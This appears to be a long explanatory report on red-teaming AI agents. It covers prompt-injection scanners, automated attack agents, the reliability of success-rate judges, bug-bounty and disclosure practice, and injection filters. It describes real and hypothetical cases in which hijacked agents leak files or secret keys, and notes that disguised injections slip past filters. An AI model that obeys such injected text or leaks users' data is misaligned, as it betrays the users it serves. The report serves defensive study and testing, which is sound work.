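Other tools let a company check an agent's add-ons before installing them. Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector check skills. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard checks both skills and MCP servers, and looks for known flaws in the software that runs AI systems.

A scanner of this kind works more like antivirus software than like garak or PyRIT. It searches the add-on's files for warning signs, such as an instruction to hide something from the user or a script that sends login keys to an outside address. Fixed patterns can catch known tricks. A language model can also compare a skill's stated purpose with what its instructions and scripts would do, though a hostile skill may be written to mislead that model too.

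The result applies only to the version the scanner read, so the company should record each approved tool description and scan again if it changes. The company can use DeepTeam to test its own agent against corrupted tool descriptions.

### Can an agent run the tests itself?

With PyRIT and garak, the tester still has to choose attacks, set them up and interpret the results. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that does much of this. The three work at Dreadnode, which sells AI security software. A tester describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of rewriting a prompt and 130 evaluators. It writes a Python script, runs it and summarises the results. The tester can then ask it to try another attack or concentrate on partial successes. The underlying code is open source,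 but to use the agent, testers need access to Dreadnode's platform and must pay for computing and storage.

Dheekonda and colleagues say this shortens the work from weeks to hours. Their evidence is one test of Meta's Llama Scout, a model released in 2025. The agent pursued 68 harmful or biased goals, using three attack strategies and five settings for rewriting prompts. It ran 674 attacks, with 7,727 attempts in total, in about three hours, and the researchers wrote no code.

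The three hours are believable, but the researchers did not measure the weeks they compare them with. Nobody did the same job with PyRIT or by hand, and the researchers acknowledge they have not compared the agent's choices with an expert's. They also say, based on their company's own work, that a full assessment would take days. The case study targeted a bare model, so nobody had to map permissions, set up a test inbox or work out whether a leaked file had reached an outsider.

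Microsoft had made almost the same claim two years earlier for PyRIT, which Dheekonda helped build. Microsoft (2024) reported that its red team had generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored a Copilot system's replies in hours instead of weeks. Ordinary automation had therefore already sped up sending and scoring prompts, and the new agent mainly saves the time a tester would spend writing scripts. That saving could be large for someone who doesn't program, but the case study cannot show how large.

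Its headline success rate of 85% is also generous. That figure matches 573 recorded findings divided by 674 attacks, but 152 of the findings were of low severity, and the totals imply that the researchers counted these as refusals in their own breakdown. That breakdown lists 401 full jailbreaks (59.5% of attacks) and 20 partial ones. The same model, Kimi K2, was both attacker and judge, which garak's documentation advises against because the judge may miss successful attacks.

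There is better evidence that automation helps in general. Dheekonda and colleagues cite Mulla and colleagues (2025), who analyzed 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, though some of the gap may come from more skilled participants choosing to automate. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) add in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that automation lets testers repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is.

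### Where can beginners practise?

Beginners need targets they have permission to attack, such as Gandalf, a free online game from the security company Lakera. Players try to get a secret password out of a language model whose defences improve at each level. The first release of Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT included a demonstration that attacked Gandalf automatically, so a learner could try the game by hand and then see how the tool attacked it.

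Gandalf teaches direct attacks on a chatbot. A learner can practise indirect injection with PyRIT's AI Recruiter demonstration or with AgentDojo, where an agent can make mistakes without harming anyone. The agent's tool calls are often more instructive than its final answer because they show where the attack began to change its behaviour.

A learner can also avoid paying for a hosted model by running a small open model at home with the free program Ollama and scanning it with garak. For practice with the tool alone, garak has a dummy target that repeats each prompt back, which helps show whether a detector wrongly counts a repeated prompt as a successful attack.

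Installing several tools can cause conflicts between the software packages they need. Databricks' open-source BlackIce bundles 14 security tools, including PyRIT, in a single container. The Cloud Security Alliance points beginners to Microsoft's training courses on PyRIT and AI red teaming.

### Which tools suit the mail assistant?

The company could use garak first, while it is choosing a model. Scanning each candidate with the assistant's system prompt would reveal obvious weaknesses with little effort, and a later scan could show whether an update had brought any back. A good score would be only weak evidence that the finished assistant is secure, because these scans would not include its inbox, files or sending tool.

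RAMPART fits best once developers have a working assistant. They could plant a hostile email in the test inbox, ask the assistant for a summary, and fail the test if it sends a message to an outside address. They could rerun the test after every change to the assistant's prompt, tools or model. Promptfoo would add variety by generating requests an employee might make to see restricted files. The company would scan any new skill or MCP server before adding it.

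Before release, a security tester could use PyRIT for longer attacks that adapt to the assistant's replies. A company with one or two developers and no specialist would probably do better to start with RAMPART and promptfoo and hire someone for the PyRIT testing. An agent like Dreadnode's could reduce the programming, but the tester would still have to read what it did and decide whether it had tested the right things.

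None of these tools replaces the planning, the mapping of permissions or the direct checks on the file search and the sending tool. A person also has to look for combinations of small faults. For example, a tool that only scored Copilot's replies could easily have missed EchoLeak, because the data left through an approved Microsoft service.

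## How far can the tools' results be trusted?

Suppose the mail assistant's developers scan two candidate models and get attack success rates of 40% and 30%. The models could still be equally vulnerable, because the rate also depends on how the tool judged the replies and how many attempts it made. Several studies have found that some of these effects are larger than the differences between models that people use scanners to find.

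### One set of responses, two rates

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the attack success rate as an average of yes-or-no labels:

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is one of N attack prompts and M(xᵢ) is the model's response to it. E is the evaluator, which returns 1 if it classifies the attack as successful and 0 if not. A different evaluator can therefore produce a different rate from the same responses.

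Two evaluators can report different attack success rates for the same 100 responses. A keyword evaluator counts every response without a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot help", as a success. If 60 responses contain such a phrase, it reports a rate of 40%. A language model might classify only 25 of the other 40 as doing what the attacker wanted and 15 as off topic. It might also count 5 of the 60 responses with refusal phrases as successes because they apologised and then complied. It would then report a rate of 30%.

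The two evaluators classify 20 responses differently, but their rates differ by only 10 points because some of the differences cancel out. If 15 responses had apologised and then complied, both rates would have been 40%, even though the evaluators would have classified 30 responses differently. Matching rates are therefore weak evidence that either evaluator is right.

### A test of garak's evaluators

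Erez and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in garak 0.13.2, using 25 of its attack categories. They attacked Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, repeated each scan three times and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's default evaluators, most of which follow fixed rules, labelled every response. The model Grok-4.1 then labelled the same responses using general instructions for recognising a successful attack.

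The labels differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. The evaluators probably define success differently in the Misleading category, since occasional misreadings are unlikely to explain so much disagreement.

To estimate which labels were better, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 disputed categories without seeing the earlier labels. Replacing Garak's default evaluators with Grok-4.1 raised agreement with GPT-5.2 from 72% to 89%, though the default evaluators still did better in four categories.

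A company can get much of the benefit cheaply. Replacing only the few evaluators where it would help most raised accuracy to 82% and added $0.15 to the cost of a scan, compared with $5.25 for replacing all of them. Accuracy peaked at about 90% with 17 replaced, then fell slightly as more were replaced.

Erez and colleagues also gave each success rate an error band based on how often Grok-4.1 and the verifier disagreed. The bands are up to 33 percentage points either way, so at the widest, a measured rate of 50% could mean anything from 17% to 83%. This is a worst case, because the rate would move by the full 33 points only if every disagreement went in the same direction.

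### The verifier is also a model

Both accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 labelling responses correctly. Erez and colleagues compared its labels with a person's on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. GPT-5.2 wrongly counted 10 failed attacks as successes and missed 4 real successes. This is reassuring about the average, but the person was the paper's first author, and 200 responses across 25 categories is only about eight per category. The errors were also concentrated in a few categories. For example, in attacks that use encoded text, GPT-5.2 sometimes counted a partly decoded message as a success.

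Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 may also make some of the same mistakes, since both are language models that followed general instructions. Where a fixed rule was right and both models were wrong, the study would have counted the rule as wrong. Two other judges, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, agreed with the verifier 85% and 82% of the time, so the improvement over garak's defaults doesn't depend on Grok-4.1 alone. But a majority vote of the three judges scored 88%, slightly below Grok-4.1 by itself. The verifier was also the same model throughout.

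Adding more models can't fully solve this problem, so a person has to read a sample of the responses. People testing agents can often avoid the problem by checking what the agent did instead of what it wrote, as in the mail assistant's test.

### The 2024 warning

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues had found similar errors in October 2024. For *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, they ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models and labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand. Garak's evaluators had an error rate of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. The language-model evaluators in PyRIT and Giskard were more reliable but also made mistakes.

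Some scoring errors counted successful attacks as failures. One fixed rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had just agreed to write unethical content. Another rule missed a success because the response lacked a colon. A language model used as a judge detected harmful advice in a response but marked the attack as a failure because the response also contained a refusal.

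The four tools also produced very different success rates for jailbreaks against GPT-4o: 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. Each tool used its own prompts and evaluator, so these figures don't contradict each other. But a company that ran only one tool could easily have mistaken that tool's figure for a property of GPT-4o.

Brokman and colleagues proposed that a scanner should count as testing for a type of flaw only if its evaluator reaches a minimum accuracy. Garak 0.13.2 would have fallen below any reasonable minimum on malware generation, where its default evaluator agreed with the verifier only 21% of the time. The two studies are not fully independent, because both come from Fujitsu researchers and share two authors.

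### When the errors change the ranking

Evaluators can disagree even about which of two models is safer, so developers can't assume that an evaluator's errors will cancel out when they compare models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight common evaluators to label 520 responses from Llama 2 and 520 from Llama 3, all produced with the same jailbreak method. One classifier put the attack's success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool put it at 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A human annotator found little difference, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

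The same study shows how much a scoring cutoff can matter. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The success rate was 4.6% when Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

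The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. If the true success rate, α, is 50%, the expected reported rate is 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If α is 2%, the expected reported rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%, and about three-quarters of the reported successes are false. This matters more as models improve, because standard attacks on some recent ones succeed about 1% of the time.

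The judge's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the reported success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes in the first system and counts more failures as successes in the second. A tester therefore needs to measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

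Even with a perfect judge, a comparison of attacks is misleading if one gets far more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published result in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one scored 31%. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, while the older method had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. When the researchers repeated plain harmful requests 50 times against Llama 2, at a setting that made its replies very random, 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success.

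### Does finding more attacks produce a better defence?

Developers also use attack tools in training. They collect injections that have worked against a model and train it to ignore them. But the tool that finds the most attacks may not produce the most resistant model. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the reverse seems to have happened.

Researchers compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which each train an attacking model by rewarding it when an injection succeeds. They ran both against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and succeeded at least once on 69% of the pairs. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and succeeded on 33%.

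The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo with three attack methods not used in training. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 47.5% of the pairs and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks in 27.5%.

He and colleagues think repeated techniques are a likely cause. Once an attacking model has found one technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but the features that do this respond to differences in wording, so the attacking model can satisfy them by rephrasing the same technique. A model trained on thousands of versions of one technique may learn to resist few others.

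To test this explanation, they had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these techniques explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. The researchers also built their own attacker and rewarded it for new techniques. Its score reached about 0.6, and a copy of Qwen3-4B trained on its attacks had a worst-case hijacking rate of 20%.

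These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. The new attacker also found the most attacks, 8,299, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The collections differed in other ways too, including how the tools sampled the tasks. He and colleagues had not compared the technique scores with human judgements, and they say they have not shown that repetition is the only cause. *PISmith* (2026), the paper that introduced the tool, provides separate evidence that variety helps the attacker, reporting stronger attacks after training on more varied examples.

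### How much can 40 tasks show?

The two hijacking rates come from 19 successes in 40 task pairs and 11 successes in 40. To find the range of true rates that could plausibly lie behind such results, a tester can calculate a 95% Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96. The interval is 33% to 62% for the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 16% to 43% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. If we treat the two results as independent, the interval for the 20-point difference between them is about −1 to 39 points. The larger collection may therefore have produced a much worse defence or a roughly equal one, but a much better one is unlikely.

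Both copies were tested on the same 40 pairs, so the results for each pair could show more clearly than the totals whether the difference is real. If the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks failed only on pairs where the other copy also failed, the other copy's eight extra failures would be strong evidence of a real difference, but chance could explain the gap if the two failed on mostly different pairs.

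He and colleagues also tried another model and another training method. PISmith's attacks gave the worse defence in three of the four combinations, but outside the main result the gaps were only one or two task pairs. The 47.5% figure also overstates the risk on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose pairs on which simpler attacks had beaten the untrained Qwen3-4B.

The choice of interval formula matters in small tests. If none of 40 attempts succeeds, the simplest textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the attack can never work. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to about 9%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no results. With 400 tasks, a measured rate of 47.5% would have a margin of about 5 points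 either way.

### Skill scanners on identical inputs

Companies that scan skills before installing them need to know whether a warning concerns the real danger. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) compared four scanners on 345 skills, each with a known malicious change. It counted how often a scanner raised any warning and how often a warning identified the planted change. The table gives the results for the 165 skills from Skill-Inject, a public benchmark. The ranges reflect uncertainty about whether some warnings referred to the planted change.

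| Scanner | Language model | Any warning | Planted change identified | Warnings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | None | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1 | $0 |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | None | 80% | 30–32% | 281 | $0 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 79% | 673 | $8.60 |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 99% | 799 | $23.42 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96% | 47–86% | 169 | $22.87 |
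| SkillSecurer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 199 | $15.62 |

When SkillSpector ran without a language model, most of its warnings missed the planted change, so counting any warning as a detection makes it look more useful than it is. A reviewer who fixed only what it reported would often still install the malicious instruction. Adding Claude Sonnet 5 greatly improved both scanners that could run without a language model, for 5 to 14 cents per skill. It also gave reviewers more to read, because each scanner then produced more than four warnings per skill.

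SkillSecurer's perfect score calls for some caution because Mecca and colleagues built the tool they were testing. They chose Claude Sonnet 5 after it gave SkillSecurer its best result on these same 165 skills, then used it for every scanner. With the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer identified 97% of the planted changes in this set and 92% in the other 180 skills, which the researchers generated themselves. They also used a language model to decide whether the other scanners' warnings matched the planted changes, and its decisions agreed with a manual check in 81% of 64 cases.

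Since every skill in the test was malicious, a scanner that flagged everything would have scored 100% for raising a warning. The researchers therefore ran SkillSecurer on another 130 skills that were probably harmless. It flagged 45 of them, with 87 warnings in total. Human reviewers confirmed 74 of those warnings as real weaknesses, though none looked like a deliberate attack. The other scanners were not run on these skills, so the results can't show which scanner best balances detection against false alarms.

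### What should a test report state?

Researchers often leave out the details readers need to interpret a success rate. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They recommend stating what counts as success and reporting the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff. They also suggest checking whether a comparison still holds under a second evaluator.

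For a security test, the report should cover at least five things. The examples describe a possible test of the mail assistant.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The rule or judge, and its error rate on responses that a person has labelled | A script searched the outside mailbox for the invented file. A person checked all 50 results and found no errors. |
| Number of trials | Successes and runs for each attack, with an interval | 6 successes in 50 runs, or 12%, with an interval of 6% to 24% |
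| Attacker budget | Attempts allowed per goal, and what the attacker learned between them | One fixed email per run, with no replies and no revisions |
| Model version | The exact model, harness, settings and defences, with the test dates | The provider's dated model name, the assistant's build number and the mail filter's settings |
| Distinct techniques | How many different methods the tester tried, how many worked, and how the tester grouped them | One technique, a false claim that the employee had already approved the message |

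There is no agreed way to count distinct techniques. A tester with 30 working emails can group them by hand, treating emails that differ only in names and wording as one technique. Grouping 7,000 would probably require a language model, in which case the tester should report the model's version and instructions and check a sample of its decisions.

The tester should also keep the responses and the logs of tool calls. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the saved results from earlier work were not detailed enough. If a company later finds a fault in its evaluator, it can use the original responses to correct the old success rate without repeating the attacks.

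## How are these flaws reported, rated and tracked?

Suppose an outside researcher discovers that a hostile email can make the mail assistant send a file to a stranger. By custom, the researcher tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gets the fix to users before most attackers learn of the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

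A published flaw, such as EchoLeak, usually gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Large vendors often assign the numbers for their own products. Each CVE record describes the flaw and normally lists the affected versions, which a scanner can compare with the software a company has installed.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. A formula calculates the score from the scorer's answers to fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the system, how hard the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's help, and what harm it does. Scores of 9 or above are critical, and Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3. Under CVSS 3.1, the hostile email would score 6.5 (medium) if it exposed confidential files only after an employee asked for a summary. It would score 7.5 (high) if the assistant read new mail by itself, because the attack would then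 need no help from the employee.

### Where language models fit badly

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The closest is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker can expect repeatable success. If the hostile email works 12% of the time, one scorer might rate the complexity high, which lowers the score from 6.5 to 5.3. Another might rate it low because the attacker can send more emails, which leaves the score at 6.5.

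Vendors have the same difficulty when they check a report. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) write that Google's staff may fail to reproduce an attack even with a clear video of it. They can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about one time in a hundred. If it works that rarely, they would need about 300 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

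A researcher who finds a flaw in a shared model may need to warn many companies. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but other companies that build on those models may need a warning too. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations. Security specialists already have a formal protocol, Vultron, for coordinating several vendors. *FLARE-AI* (2026) argues that such coordination is particularly important for AI, because one attack often affects many models or providers.

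A third problem is tracking versions, because a company that rents a model may not know when the provider has changed it. Brown and Jaycox warn that a flaw can disappear and reappear as the training changes. Microsoft therefore asks researchers for the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google wants complaints about harmful content sent through each product's feedback button, which records the model version. These records help the vendor's engineers, but customers still have no equivalent of a CVE record.

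### Is a successful injection already a vulnerability?

Suppose a stranger's email makes the mail assistant write its summary in rhyme and does nothing else. The injection has worked, but nobody has lost any data.

Some researchers would already call this a vulnerability, because the assistant obeyed a stranger and the next email might contain a more harmful instruction. A vendor that waits for a complete theft before acting may block one route and leave the weakness in place. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) make a related argument that vendors should write disclosure policies specifically for AI flaws, because attackers exploit rules that a model has learned from data, which older threat models don't cover.

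Others judge a flaw by its outcome. Piao and colleagues argue that a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through SQL or a language model. By the same reasoning, the rhyming summary is not a vulnerability. The vendor already knows that outside text can confuse a model, and another example gives its engineers nothing specific to fix.

The large vendors mostly pay according to what an attack achieves. Microsoft rates a prompt injection critical if it steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf without any interaction from the victim, and important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft doesn't count revealing the system prompt as a vulnerability, so the first step in Thacker's bug-hunting method would earn nothing by itself.

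Google's AI bug bounty programme evidently pays for what a prompt injection does to a victim, not for the injection itself. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, two Google employees, say in their poster *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)* that the programme covers data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection.

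OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of an outsider's text hijacking a victim's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce, but it excludes some serious ones, such as an email that works 12% of the time but that the attacker can send repeatedly.

Anthropic limits its public bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. The policy has no general rule on prompt injection, so a researcher has to show that the fault lies in the product and not only in the model's answers.

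| Vendor and programme | Pays for | Excludes | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products (SecurityWeek) | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues, injection without a covered effect | Up to $20,000 for account changes and $15,000 for data theft |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Injection that harms another user, as well as ordinary code and access flaws | Injection that affects only the attacker, system-prompt leaks, harmful content | $250 to $30,000, with a normal limit of $8,000 for the category that includes prompt injection |
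| OpenAI, safety bounty | Reliable hijacking of a victim's agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, evasion of account restrictions | Jailbreaks and general content-policy bypasses | None in the launch announcement |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code, with a working demonstration | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 for a report that leads only to a documentation change |

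Microsoft pays larger awards for familiar kinds of flaw. A critical code injection can earn $30,000, while a critical prompt injection normally earns at most $8,000. If an attack qualifies under several categories, Microsoft pays the highest award, so bug hunters have good reason to trace an attack to an ordinary coding fault if they can.

Brown and Jaycox say Google excludes jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session, staff struggle to decide when two are duplicates, and a model may have infinitely many. These are reasonable objections to paying the first person who reports each jailbreak, but jailbreaks can still do harm. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, pay for them separately. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its private programme's reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic runs a model safety bounty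 for people who apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Smaller vendors often have no rules for reporting flaws. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined, 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among policies that addressed the subject, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection and 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

A company can sensibly set payments by outcome, but it should also record flaws whose outcomes are trivial. The rhyming summary proves that a stranger's text can control the assistant. If the company later adds a payment tool, the same flaw becomes serious even though the model has not changed.

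### Findings without a number or a fix

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how researcher Aonan Guan hijacked three agents that work on the code-hosting site GitHub. Guan put instructions in the titles and comments that developers use to discuss code, and the agents revealed secret keys. Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the companies issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

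GitHub had first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce". Anthropic added to the security advice in its documentation and paid $100, which matches the amount its current rules set for documentation changes. This response makes users responsible for managing the danger. Whatever the vendors thought about the model's part in the attack, users needed a warning, because someone with an older version of the tool may never reread the documentation and a scanner can't flag a flaw that has no record.

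Google declined to fix another reported flaw. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (October 2025) reported that a researcher had used invisible characters to hide instructions in emails and calendar invitations. Gemini read them when a user asked for a summary. Google called this social engineering (the manipulation of a person) and left the responsibility with the user. That reasoning is weak for invisible text, because careful users can normally protect themselves from a deceptive email only by reading it, and they can't see these instructions.

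Vendors also change how they classify flaws. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, a researcher showed that injected text could make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account, up to 30 MB at a time. Anthropic first classified this as a "model safety issue" and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. It later accepted that reports of such data theft were in scope.

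### Legal protection and a shared way to report

A researcher who probes a product without permission may lose an account or face a lawsuit. A study described by Stanford HAI found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) later proposed three remedies, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025): a standard report form with rules for good-faith research, a legal "safe harbor" against lawsuits and account bans, and a central body that would pass reports to every affected developer. The proposals cover biased and false output as well as security flaws.

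Companies have since adopted parts of it. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if somebody else makes a legal claim against them. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. The mail assistant's maker could therefore authorise tests of its own software but could not give permission on behalf of the model's provider. Anthropic's bounty policy has its own safe harbour, though Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith.

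The report form and the central body have made less progress. In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, a free system that lets a researcher fill in six required fields and send one report to several developers and databases. It was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks.

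Easier reporting could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes how Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that describe only a theoretical flaw. A form that reaches a dozen companies at once would need similar checks, because one bad report could waste time at every company.

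### Scores and databases made for AI

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* adapts traditional severity scoring to AI. Version 0.5, from 2025, concentrated on agents and combined two scores:

AIVSS = ((CVSS score + agent risk score) / 2) × threat multiplier

The agent risk score runs from 0 to 10 and rises with traits such as autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. The multiplier depends on whether a working attack exists. This lets scorers record what an agent can do, which CVSS does not. But averaging the two scores can understate a severe flaw. A data leak with a CVSS score of 9 in a simple assistant with an agent risk score of 3 would get at most 6, although the victim would lose the same files. The formula also does not include a measured success rate.

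Public databases collect different kinds of evidence. The CVE list covers flaws in particular products, MITRE ATLAS covers attack techniques, and the AI Incident Database covers harm that journalists, users and researchers have reported. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database and linked 320 of them to the vendors they studied. Most involved harmful or false content, while vendors' policies and academic papers focused on technical flaws.

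All these collections miss unpublished flaws, including those that researchers report under non-disclosure agreements. The CVE list also lacks Guan's three findings, and an incident database is unlikely to include a flaw that a tester found before it hurt anyone. A company that finds no entry for a product has therefore learned very little about the product's safety. The 12 reporting systems that Zhu and colleagues compared also collected different details and classified harm in incompatible ways.

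### Should researchers publish working attacks?

With ordinary software, a researcher can usually publish a working attack once users have had time to install the fix. Others can then check the claim, test their own systems and see whether the fix works. Google accepts this arrangement but requires time to fix a flaw before it pays. Brown and Jaycox say "we buy bugs, not silence". Anthropic also supports publication, but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else.

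Withholding details is easier to justify when a fix for one product leaves others exposed. An attack that works on one model often works on others, so a researcher who publishes as soon as the first vendor is ready may help attackers exploit many other models. Some people skip private reporting and post jailbreaks on social media, which Longpre described in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* as "a little bit of the Wild West".

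Secrecy also has limits. Chang and colleagues' program could cheaply generate new strings to get planted documents retrieved, so hiding one string would not protect anyone from an attacker who had the program. Defenders also need enough detail to reproduce the test. For the hostile email, a reasonable compromise would be to publish the route, the permissions involved, the success rate and the fix, and to share the exact wording privately with affected vendors and other testers. If a vendor refuses to act, the researcher can still warn users to disconnect the sending tool without giving attackers a message to copy.

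## Which defences hold up against determined testing?

The mail assistant's maker could try to filter out a hostile email before the model reads it, train the model to ignore the email's instructions, or have the surrounding software block harmful actions regardless of the model's output. Filters and training stop many ordinary attacks, but researchers who attacked them persistently have usually got through. Software restrictions protect much more reliably, but they rule out some of the tasks people want agents for.

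Wang and colleagues sorted 41 published defences into 18 that screen or reword text, 7 that change or monitor the model, and 16 that restrict what the agent does. None protected against attacks that make an agent unusable, for example by trapping it in an endless loop.

### Filters that look for injected text

A typical filter is a small model trained on harmless text and known injections. It gives each new email a score, and the software blocks any email that scores above a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless email.

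*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) measured this trade-off on 369 attacks and 111 harmless questions written for a programming tutor. NeMo Guardrails stopped every attack but blocked 16% of the harmless questions and took about 1.5 seconds per query. Meta's Prompt Guard blocked only 3.6% of the harmless questions but let 38% of the attacks through. A filter that wrongly blocked 3.6% of emails would block 36 a day at a company that received 1,000 genuine emails daily.

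Papers that propose filters often report better results than this. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, combined a filter with stricter prompts and a check on the model's answers. Across seven models, all now old, the attack success rate fell from 73.2% to 8.7%. But the 847 attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to the defence.

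An attacker can also disguise an injection as ordinary content. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, disguised attempts succeeded 3.4% of the time, the same rate as attempts that openly tried to override the rules. A filter that caught every open attempt would therefore have left an equally effective method available.

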